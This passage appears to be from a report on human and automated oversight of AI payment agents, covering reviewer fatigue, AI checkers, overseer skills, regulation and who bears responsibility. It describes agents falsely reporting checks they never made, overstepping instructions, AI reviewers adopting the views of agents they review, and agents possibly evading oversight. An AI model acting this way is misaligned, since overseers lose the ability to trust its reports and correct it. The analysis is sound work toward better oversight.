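Sending reviewers fewer requests is the remedy with the most support, though most of that support is indirect. The testers refused less often as requests accumulated, and too many requests can also lead people to turn review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had set the agent to act without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic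 study in which new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave it more freedom.

Some ways of reducing approval requests are dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue by silently widening what the agent can do.

Agents can also ask for approval less often if users approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. They may read plans more carefully, but it may also be that plans need changing more often, or that users think of something better once they see one. Nobody has yet planted errors in both plans and single requests to compare how often users catch them. Users can also approve a sound plan without seeing that one of its steps will go wrong. For example,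 "compare the invoice with the contract, then pay" would also describe the mistaken payment to the cleaning firm.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries. Ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium's annual passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Clearer displays are worth having for the time they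 save, but companies can't assume that they let fewer errors through.

A reviewer can also record her own judgement before seeing the agent's. For the cleaning firm's invoice, the software would show her the documents and ask what the company owes. She would enter €1,200, and only then learn that the agent proposed paying €1,480. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of measure with people using an AI decision aid. It reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but they disliked it. No comparable test has been done with people supervising agents. The method also makes the reviewer repeat part of the agent's work, so it suits a few large payments better than all 200 escalations.

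Rotating reviewers could plausibly help them catch agents' errors, because in the field study approvals rose more with each reviewer's own experience than with the passing months. Airport screeners usually change position about every 20 minutes. But none of the studies here measured whether rotation helps people catch agents' errors. None tested regular practice without the agent either, though the colonoscopy study suggests it might help. At the payments company, each reviewer could process 20 invoices by hand every week, which would take little time and would also prepare her for a day when the agent is switched off.

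Telling reviewers what they missed may be the most promising of the cheap measures, because participants in the programming experiment improved between rounds. The effect of one visible failure may not last long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only one of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, it is a reason to plant errors regularly instead of holding one training day a year.

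### Replacing reviewers with software

One argument for removing human reviewers is that they caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while software caught 89%. Software can also check every action in seconds, and Anthropic's check blocked the same share of commands late in a session as early on. Older research gives some reason to doubt that adding a person always helps. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Most of those experiments were about AI that gives advice, so they are background rather than a test of supervising agents.

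Anthropic's check is a separate AI model that compares the agent's actions with the user's requests. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might influence its decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain an attacker's instructions. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them.

In an early evaluation, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A payment check with that rate would hold up about eight good payments a day, which a clerk could easily handle. The evaluated check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, someone had asked the agent to tidy up a piece of work, and the check treated this as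 permission to overwrite the work's history. A payment check could make the same error if it treated "keep this supplier happy" as consent to a higher price.

In ordinary use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had mostly chosen their own setting, and another AI model graded the harm, so the comparison can't show that the check caused the difference.

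The main technical objection to agents checking agents is that they may share blind spots, so that the same forged letter fools both. Similarly, METR's investigators found that their reviewing agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents under review. AI reviewers can also check less thoroughly when told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts for a wrong figure by looking up the original accounts. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true share was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error. Correcting the instruction is enough to fix this problem in the model, which is not true of a tired person.

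Human reviewers do not necessarily catch what software misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or about 5%. They did worse on these commands than on the rest. A company gains very little by having the same person review the same prompt after an automated check. A reviewer adds more if she has information the software lacks, for example if she calls the plumbing firm to ask whether it has changed its bank.

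The other objection to an automated checker is that it can blur accountability. If one vendor's agent makes the payment and another vendor's checker approves it, each vendor may blame the other, and the payments manager may blame both. The company should name one person to answer for the checker's settings and test results, as it should for the agent itself. It can't use a checker to satisfy a law that requires a human decision.

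For the payment agent, software should therefore check every payment first, and people should get fewer, harder cases with enough time to investigate them. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The company should test the software with the same planted errors it uses to test its reviewers, because the 89% figure comes from dangerous computer commands and is weak evidence about invoices.

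### Green's case against oversight rules

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. Green argued that these policies can do harm by legitimising flawed systems, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. He also argued that they make it easier for the agency and the vendor to avoid responsibility for having chosen the algorithm.

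Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

One response to bad oversight is to design it better. Gaube and colleagues cite Green's point that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, but they still specify who should oversee a system, and with what information and power to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues, who also draw on Green, add that rotation, audits and planted errors can still work when a reviewer's judgement has weakened.

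Another reply is that abolishing the requirement because reviewers often fail would harm the people affected. A sole trader whom the payment agent suspended as a suspected fraudster would lose her right to human intervention and have nobody to argue with. Green could answer that the right would help her little if the reviewer approves everything.

These replies show that oversight can be improved and is sometimes worth requiring, but not that a particular company's reviewers catch errors. Green is still right to ask for evidence, and a private company can provide much of it by planting errors in a trial before launch and measuring how many its reviewers catch. If they catch only 20% of forged bank letters after training, the company should stop the agent from changing bank accounts, because requiring a second signature from reviewers who miss just as many would mostly make the payments look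 safer.

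## The skills, authority and responsibility of oversight staff

A reviewer may approve a forged bank letter because she doesn't know what a forgery looks like, because she had only seconds to read it, or because her manager dismissed a doubt she raised. Training helps only with the first problem. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight does not happen by itself, so an organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure. They also want overseers' knowledge, skills and motivation to match the particular task.

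### Five skills and how to test them

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways a person can reduce harm from an AI system, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. *Synergy* means overriding bad outputs and trusting good ones, ideally so well that the person and the system do better together than either does alone. For the payment agent, a handover requires someone who can still process an invoice by hand. Detecting errors without holding up good payments takes a wider mix of skills.

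An overseer has to be able to read a trace and separate what the agent did from what it reported doing. In the cleaning firm case, this meant noticing that the agent reported a price check but never opened the signed contract. An employer could test this skill by giving candidates twelve short traces of fictional payments, half of them with a false or incomplete report, without revealing how many are faulty. The other half are sound so that a candidate who distrusts every report doesn't get full marks. Someone guessing would classify ten or more correctly only about 2% of the time. Candidates should also point to the line that proves each fault.

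Testing whether a candidate understands permissions needs a separate exercise. The candidate gets a list of what the agent may do on its own, including editing supplier records and making payments of up to €1,667, and has to find a way to send €5,000 to an unapproved account. One answer is to change a known supplier's account number and then make three payments of just under €1,667. Someone who considers each permission separately will probably miss this.

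Overseers need only simple statistics, but they have to be able to judge how strongly a test result supports a claim. Suppose a vendor says that a new version of the agent has cut errors by 60%, because in 1,000 test payments each, the old version made five errors and the new one made two. If the two versions were equally good, their seven errors would still split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. A candidate for an oversight job doesn't have to calculate that, only to say that seven errors are too few and ask for a larger test. To have an 80% chance of confirming an improvement of this size, the company would need to test about 6,000 payments with each version. Checking all 12,000 at €5 each would cost €60,000, so a good candidate might also ask whether confirming the improvement is worth that much.

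An overseer who knows the business process can more easily notice what is missing. To test this, an employer could show candidates a repair invoice with a valid contract and a matching price, but no record that anyone did the work. A person who knows the process will ask who ordered the repair and whether that person confirmed it was done. Experienced clerks should write these cases and agree on the answers beforehand.

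In a programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, skill at the task seemed to help, but experience with agents did not. This is weak evidence that knowledge of the work matters more than familiarity with AI. The result may not apply to bookkeeping, but it suggests looking for reviewers among the clerks who used to pay the invoices.

Legal reasoning is harder to test because a candidate can memorise rules, so the employer should use facts that the manual does not cover. Suppose the agent learns from an email that a sole trader is short of cash. It offers to pay her three weeks early for a 5% discount, and offers this to no one else. Accepting would be like borrowing at roughly 90% a year. The candidate should ask whether the agent had authority to change the price, whether it could use the email for this purpose, and whether the offer was fair.

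The examiner then changes one fact. If the supplier is a limited company, much of the data protection problem disappears, though information about a named employee is still personal data. If the agent offers every supplier the same discount without using anyone's emails, there is no longer a question of purpose, but there is still a question of authority. A candidate who gives the same answer each time is reciting it from memory. The best candidates also say which facts they lack and when they would call a lawyer.

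### Willingness to stop a profitable system

An overseer may have all this knowledge and still let a doubtful agent run because it saves money and her colleagues like it. Suppose that pausing the payment agent for a day costs €4,000 in overtime, and that a bad instruction would lead to the €120,000 of overpayments in the earlier example. If a pause would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad instruction exceeds

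€4,000 ÷ €120,000 ≈ 3.3%.

If the company could later recover 75% of the overpayments, the loss would be €30,000 and the break-even chance of a fault about 13%. At a 20% chance, pausing is right with or without that recovery, even though four out of five such pauses will prove unnecessary. The overseer will learn to wait too long if her manager judges her by how often her pauses uncover a fault.

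An employer can use a drill to test how an overseer decides whether to pause an agent under pressure. The overseer works on a copy of the payment system and sees an unexplained rise in errors, while a colleague playing the payments manager phones to say that suppliers are waiting. The examiner records whether she pauses the agent, how long she takes and what she tells the manager. Some drills should have a harmless cause, such as a public holiday that made two days' invoices arrive on one day, because needless pauses hurt suppliers.

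Nobody risks a promotion in a drill, so what happened to the last person who stopped something profitable may be a better guide to whether staff will intervene. If she lost her bonus, her colleagues know it, and hiring someone braver will help only until that person learns that intervening is penalized.

### What certificates show

Professional bodies now offer certificates in AI governance and audit. The IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. Its exam covers the foundations of AI governance, laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI systems. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certificate to people who hold a recognised audit qualification. Its exam covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems,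 and audit tools and techniques.

Both exams are multiple-choice. Passing one can show that a person has studied the field and knows its vocabulary, which is useful when an employer can't judge this for itself, but not that she would notice from a trace that an agent never opened the contract, or pause an agent while the payments manager objects. A company that already tests its reviewers with seeded errors can check whether the certified ones catch more of them than the others do. If they don't, it should stop requiring the certificate.

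Surveys that ask compliance staff whether they feel ready to oversee AI have a similar weakness. Their sponsors often sell courses or software, but the greater problem is that confidence is a poor measure of skill, as the programmers who trusted faulty code showed. A company would learn more by testing its own staff on the twelve traces.

### Compliance generalists or engineers

A company can train its compliance staff or place engineers among them. One argument for training is that compliance staff already know the law and the company's policies, and are used to telling managers things they don't want to hear. Most questions in the cleaning-firm inquiry needed no engineering knowledge.

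The strongest argument for having engineers in the compliance department is that the inquiry needed one for the reruns that traced the cause. If the only available engineer works for the product team, the people under review produce the evidence, and even if they are honest, they may choose the test most likely to clear their system. An engineer in the compliance department can also tell when something a vendor calls "technically impossible" is only expensive.

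Engineers in a compliance department are expensive, and they may spend their time improving the agent because they enjoy that work and the product team asks for it. After a year of this, they would be reviewing their own work. They may also treat legal questions as technical ones, for example by measuring how accurately the agent predicts which suppliers will accept less, without asking whether it should make that prediction at all.

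Companies can't realistically expect one person to have every skill. If three in ten applicants passed each of the five tests, and the results were independent, only about one in 400 (0.3⁵) would pass them all. Real skills overlap more than this, since people who reason well about law may also reason well about statistics, but a company still can't plan to hire many such people.

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as work that several people can share, with a compliance officer monitoring communication between the operators and the developers. But these people may not share what each of them knows. For example, an engineer might see in the trace that the agent opened a proposal and think nothing of it, while a compliance officer who knows that a proposal isn't binding never sees the trace.

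The payments company could sensibly staff its oversight team mostly with trained generalists and former clerks, and include at least one engineer who does not report to the product team. Everyone should be able to read a simple trace, and the engineer should spend some time paying invoices by hand. A small company might share an engineer with another firm or hire one for a few days each quarter. Whoever is on duty when errors rise needs to be willing to stop the agent, so the team can't leave that to one specialist.

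### What the EU and Singapore require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies mainly to providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

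Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend that use without undue delay, so someone must be able to suspend it.

Under the 2026 amendments, these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, along with the other postponed high-risk rules. They probably won't apply to the payment agent, but they will apply to an agent that screens CVs and ranks applicants, which Nannini and colleagues classify as high-risk. A company that runs both might have to train only the recruitment agent's overseers, even though the payment agent can lose more money in an afternoon. That legal difference would be an odd reason to hold the two groups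 of overseers to different standards of competence.

The Act doesn't specify how many hours of training an overseer needs or what tests they must pass. A European standard is supposed to add detail on human oversight, but it was still a confidential working draft when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026. They argue that any such standard must address the gap in oversight that arises when a system takes many steps on its own. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, may lead them to evade oversight. Overseers should know about this risk because they are supposed to understand their system's limits.

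Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement. Participants in the programming experiment missed most of the hidden defects despite a written warning. A deployer that lectures every reviewer on the bias still won't know whether they can resist it.

Singapore's October 2026 guidelines are principles-based and apply to all financial institutions. Tan reports that the board and senior management should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, including by setting the institution's risk appetite and policies. Institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the first date applies to oversight and risk management systems, and the second applies to the institution's capability and its controls over an AI system's life cycle.

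Two law firms summarised the expectations for staff capability while the guidelines were still in draft. Hogan Lovells wrote that institutions should ensure that staff who develop or deploy AI are competent and behave properly, through recruitment and training programmes that are regularly reviewed. Stephenson Harwood also included staff who maintain AI systems, and noted that training and resources should be proportionate to the risk of each use. Neither summary specifically mentions overseers, whereas Article 26 does. A compliance officer who can suspend an agent arguably takes part in deploying it, so a cautious institution would apply these expectations to her as well.

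Because the requirements start in phases, an institution that prepared for each date in turn could have oversight committees and policies in place for a year before it had to show that its staff were competent to carry them out. It would do better to train people first, so that those who write the policies are competent to do so. It can draw on a handbook with case studies that MAS developed with a consortium of 24 financial firms and published in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Xinhua notes that institutions may tailor their approach to their own risks, so a small insurer with one drafting agent does not need a large bank's programme.

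### Authority to see, stop and report

Overseers can use their skills only if they have access to the evidence. The compliance officer should be able to open any trace, past instruction or permission without asking the product team, and to get bank records from the bank or the finance system. An easy test is to time how long she takes to find the trace of a payment from last month. If she has to file a request and wait three days, the product team effectively decides what she can investigate and when.

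She also needs the power to halt the agent immediately, without anyone else's approval. Restarting it can require two people, such as her and the payments manager, because a mistaken restart may cost far more than another hour's pause. The usual objection is that compliance staff have little reason to care about delays and will stop the agent too readily. This concern has some merit, since 2,000 invoices arrive every day and some suppliers need the money. The company can let her pause only part of the work, such as payments to changed accounts. It can also let the finance director end a pause, provided the director gives written reasons.

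Staff who oversee an agent need to report to someone outside the business unit that uses it. If a payments manager sets an overseer's salary and earns a bonus from the agent's savings, the overseer has a good reason to describe a serious fault as minor. The head of compliance should appraise the overseer instead, and should be able to go to the board without the payments manager's consent.

Article 38 of the EU's GDPR already gives this kind of protection to data protection officers, whom many organisations must appoint. The organisation must give the officer resources and access to the data processing. It may not instruct the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. No equivalent rule covers people who oversee payment agents, but a company could copy most of Article 38 into its own policy.

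Because the officer is independent, she sees less of the daily work. A reviewer who sits with the payments team can hear that a supplier is in trouble weeks before any record shows it. This is a reason to keep some reviewers inside the business and give someone outside it the power to assess them.

### Approving payments and assessing the process

Article 38 also forbids giving data protection officers other tasks that create a conflict of interests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in the X-FAB Dresden case that such a conflict may exist if the officer also decides why and how the organisation processes personal data, since she would then have to check her own decisions.

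The same thing can happen with an AI agent, and the payment agent's escalation table makes it more likely. Under the table, possible sanctions matches go to the compliance officer because clearing them takes legal knowledge. Suppose she clears 40 in a quarter, then samples that quarter's payments to check whether the sanctions control works. The sample includes several payments she approved. If one was unlawful, she has to report her own mistake, and even if she is honest, she may still find her original reasoning persuasive.

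The conflict can also distort what she looks for. She might examine the agent's errors thoroughly but never check whether the reviewers work too quickly, because she is one of them. And she cannot usefully write the seeded errors for a test she will take herself.

Under the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, an internal auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired if she gives assurance on an activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. The rule does not bind compliance staff, but a company could apply it to them. For example, one officer would clear sanctions matches and another would test the control, and they would not swap roles without a year's gap.

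Approving payments may also change an officer's legal position. In a 2022 notice on Rule 3110, FINRA explained when it would charge a chief compliance officer with failing to supervise. It regards the role as advisory by default, so it first asks whether the firm gave the officer supervisory responsibilities. A firm that requires its compliance officer to approve an agent's actions may be giving her those responsibilities, perhaps without telling her.

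Some managers will object, fairly, that the people who handle difficult cases understand them best, and that a company with only one compliance officer can't have her both decide cases and independently check those decisions. A small company could let her decide sanctions matches and have an outside accountant test her decisions once a year. It should be more reluctant to give her routine approvals, such as every payment above €1,667, because these require more knowledge of suppliers than of law. The payments team would also have less reason to check its own work if she approved everything.

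### Responsibility, accountability and liability

If an approved payment turns out to be wrong, people who ask who was responsible may mean different things. *Responsibility* for a task is the duty to carry it out, and here the reviewer is responsible for checking the payment. *Accountability* is the duty to explain the outcome and see that someone puts it right, which here falls to the payments manager. *Legal liability* means that someone can be legally required to pay or face a penalty.

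If the reviewer approves the €4,800 payment for the plumbing firm and the money goes to a forger, the company will usually still owe the plumber, so it bears the loss. It might discipline the reviewer, but many countries limit what an employer can recover from staff for ordinary carelessness. If the system were high-risk and the company had appointed an untrained overseer, the EU AI Act would allow a fine on the company, as the deployer, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 26 creates no separate penalty for the overseer.

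Whether the reviewer deserves blame is a moral question, and the answer may differ from the legal one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable epistemic access (the ability to find out what she needs to know about the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit her role. The paper argues that a person is effective in this sense exactly when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

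So if a company takes away an overseer's ability to prevent harm, it can't fairly blame her for that harm. Gaube and colleagues draw on the same work when they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open but a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only whether the signal to close the valve had been sent. A payments reviewer who reads "Amount matches" is relying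 on a similarly limited indicator. The legal scholar Melanie Fink uses the term *liability sponge* for a related worry, that the human overseer is there to soak up liability.

Judging people only by what they could know and prevent need not reward ignorance, because failing to look is itself a fault when looking is easy and part of the job. A manager who never asks for the reviewers' catch rate can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know it was 20%, since he could have asked. The harder problem is that responsibility can be spread so thinly that nobody has enough of it. The engineer could not have known about the forged letter, the reviewer had no time, and the manager relied on both of them. All three excuses may be sound, which would leave the plumber with nobody to hold responsible.

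### The case for naming one person

British financial regulation deals with this problem by naming the responsible people in advance. Under the *senior managers regime*, which began with banks in 2016, regulators approve the people who hold the most senior roles, including compliance oversight, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

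In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer of TSB in 2018, when the bank moved its customers to a new IT platform and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB adequately managed and supervised the outsourcing of that work. TSB received fines of £48.65 million. A manager who buys an AI payment agent from a vendor is in a comparable position, and could not rely on the vendor's assurances as a defence.

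Naming someone to answer for an agent is useful mainly because it can help prevent failures. A manager who will have to explain a failure has a reason to ask how many seeded errors the reviewers catch and to pay for a third reviewer, and everyone else knows whom to warn. This only works if the manager can decide on staff, budget and whether the agent runs. A junior "AI lead" with no budget would take the blame for a failure while having little power to prevent it.

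This approach is closer to the one taken by Sterz and colleagues than it seems, because the test of reasonable steps also depends on what the manager could have known and done. The two differ when something goes wrong that nobody could reasonably have prevented. In that case, the named manager deserves no blame and should not be fined, but still has to explain what happened, make sure the plumber gets paid and change the process.

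### A payment approved in ten seconds

Suppose the log shows that the reviewer approved the plumber's payment ten seconds after opening the case. Her share of the blame depends heavily on her workload. She has about seven minutes for each case if she and two other reviewers divide 200 escalated cases a day, but only 14.4 seconds if she alone has to approve all 2,000 payments in eight hours.

| Condition | Three reviewers, 200 cases | One reviewer, 2,000 payments |
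|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can reject or hold the payment | She can reject it, but each rejection puts her further behind |
| Epistemic access | She sees that the account has changed and has time to call the plumber | She has no time to open the letter or make a call |
| Self-control | Many false alerts tire her, but she can take a break | She can't keep her attention on a new case every 14 seconds all day |
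| Fitting intentions | She means to find errors, unless she only wants to go home early | She may mean to, but the company rewards her for clearing the queue |

In the first version, the reviewer had the warning, the telephone number and enough time to check, but she approved the case in ten seconds. It is fair to hold her partly to blame. The company should still hear her explanation, since she may have tried to call the plumber before opening the case and reached the forger's accomplice instead. The mistake alone would prove little, because even a careful reviewer may miss 40% of errors. The speed of her approval is stronger evidence against her, especially if she approved other cases just as quickly.

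In the second version, she has to approve 2,000 payments a day, which gives her 14.4 seconds for each, so she could not have spent much longer than ten seconds. Dismissing her would change nothing, because her replacement would have the same amount of time. If she could have safely complained about the workload, she bears some responsibility for not doing so. But she did not decide that one person should approve that many payments.

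The payments manager has to answer for the process in both versions. In the first, he might have taken reasonable steps if he measured catch rates, looked into very fast approvals and acted on what he found. In the second, he could have worked out with a single division that the review could not work. If the compliance officer had warned him of this in writing and the finance director had refused to pay for more reviewers, the finance director would bear most of the blame.
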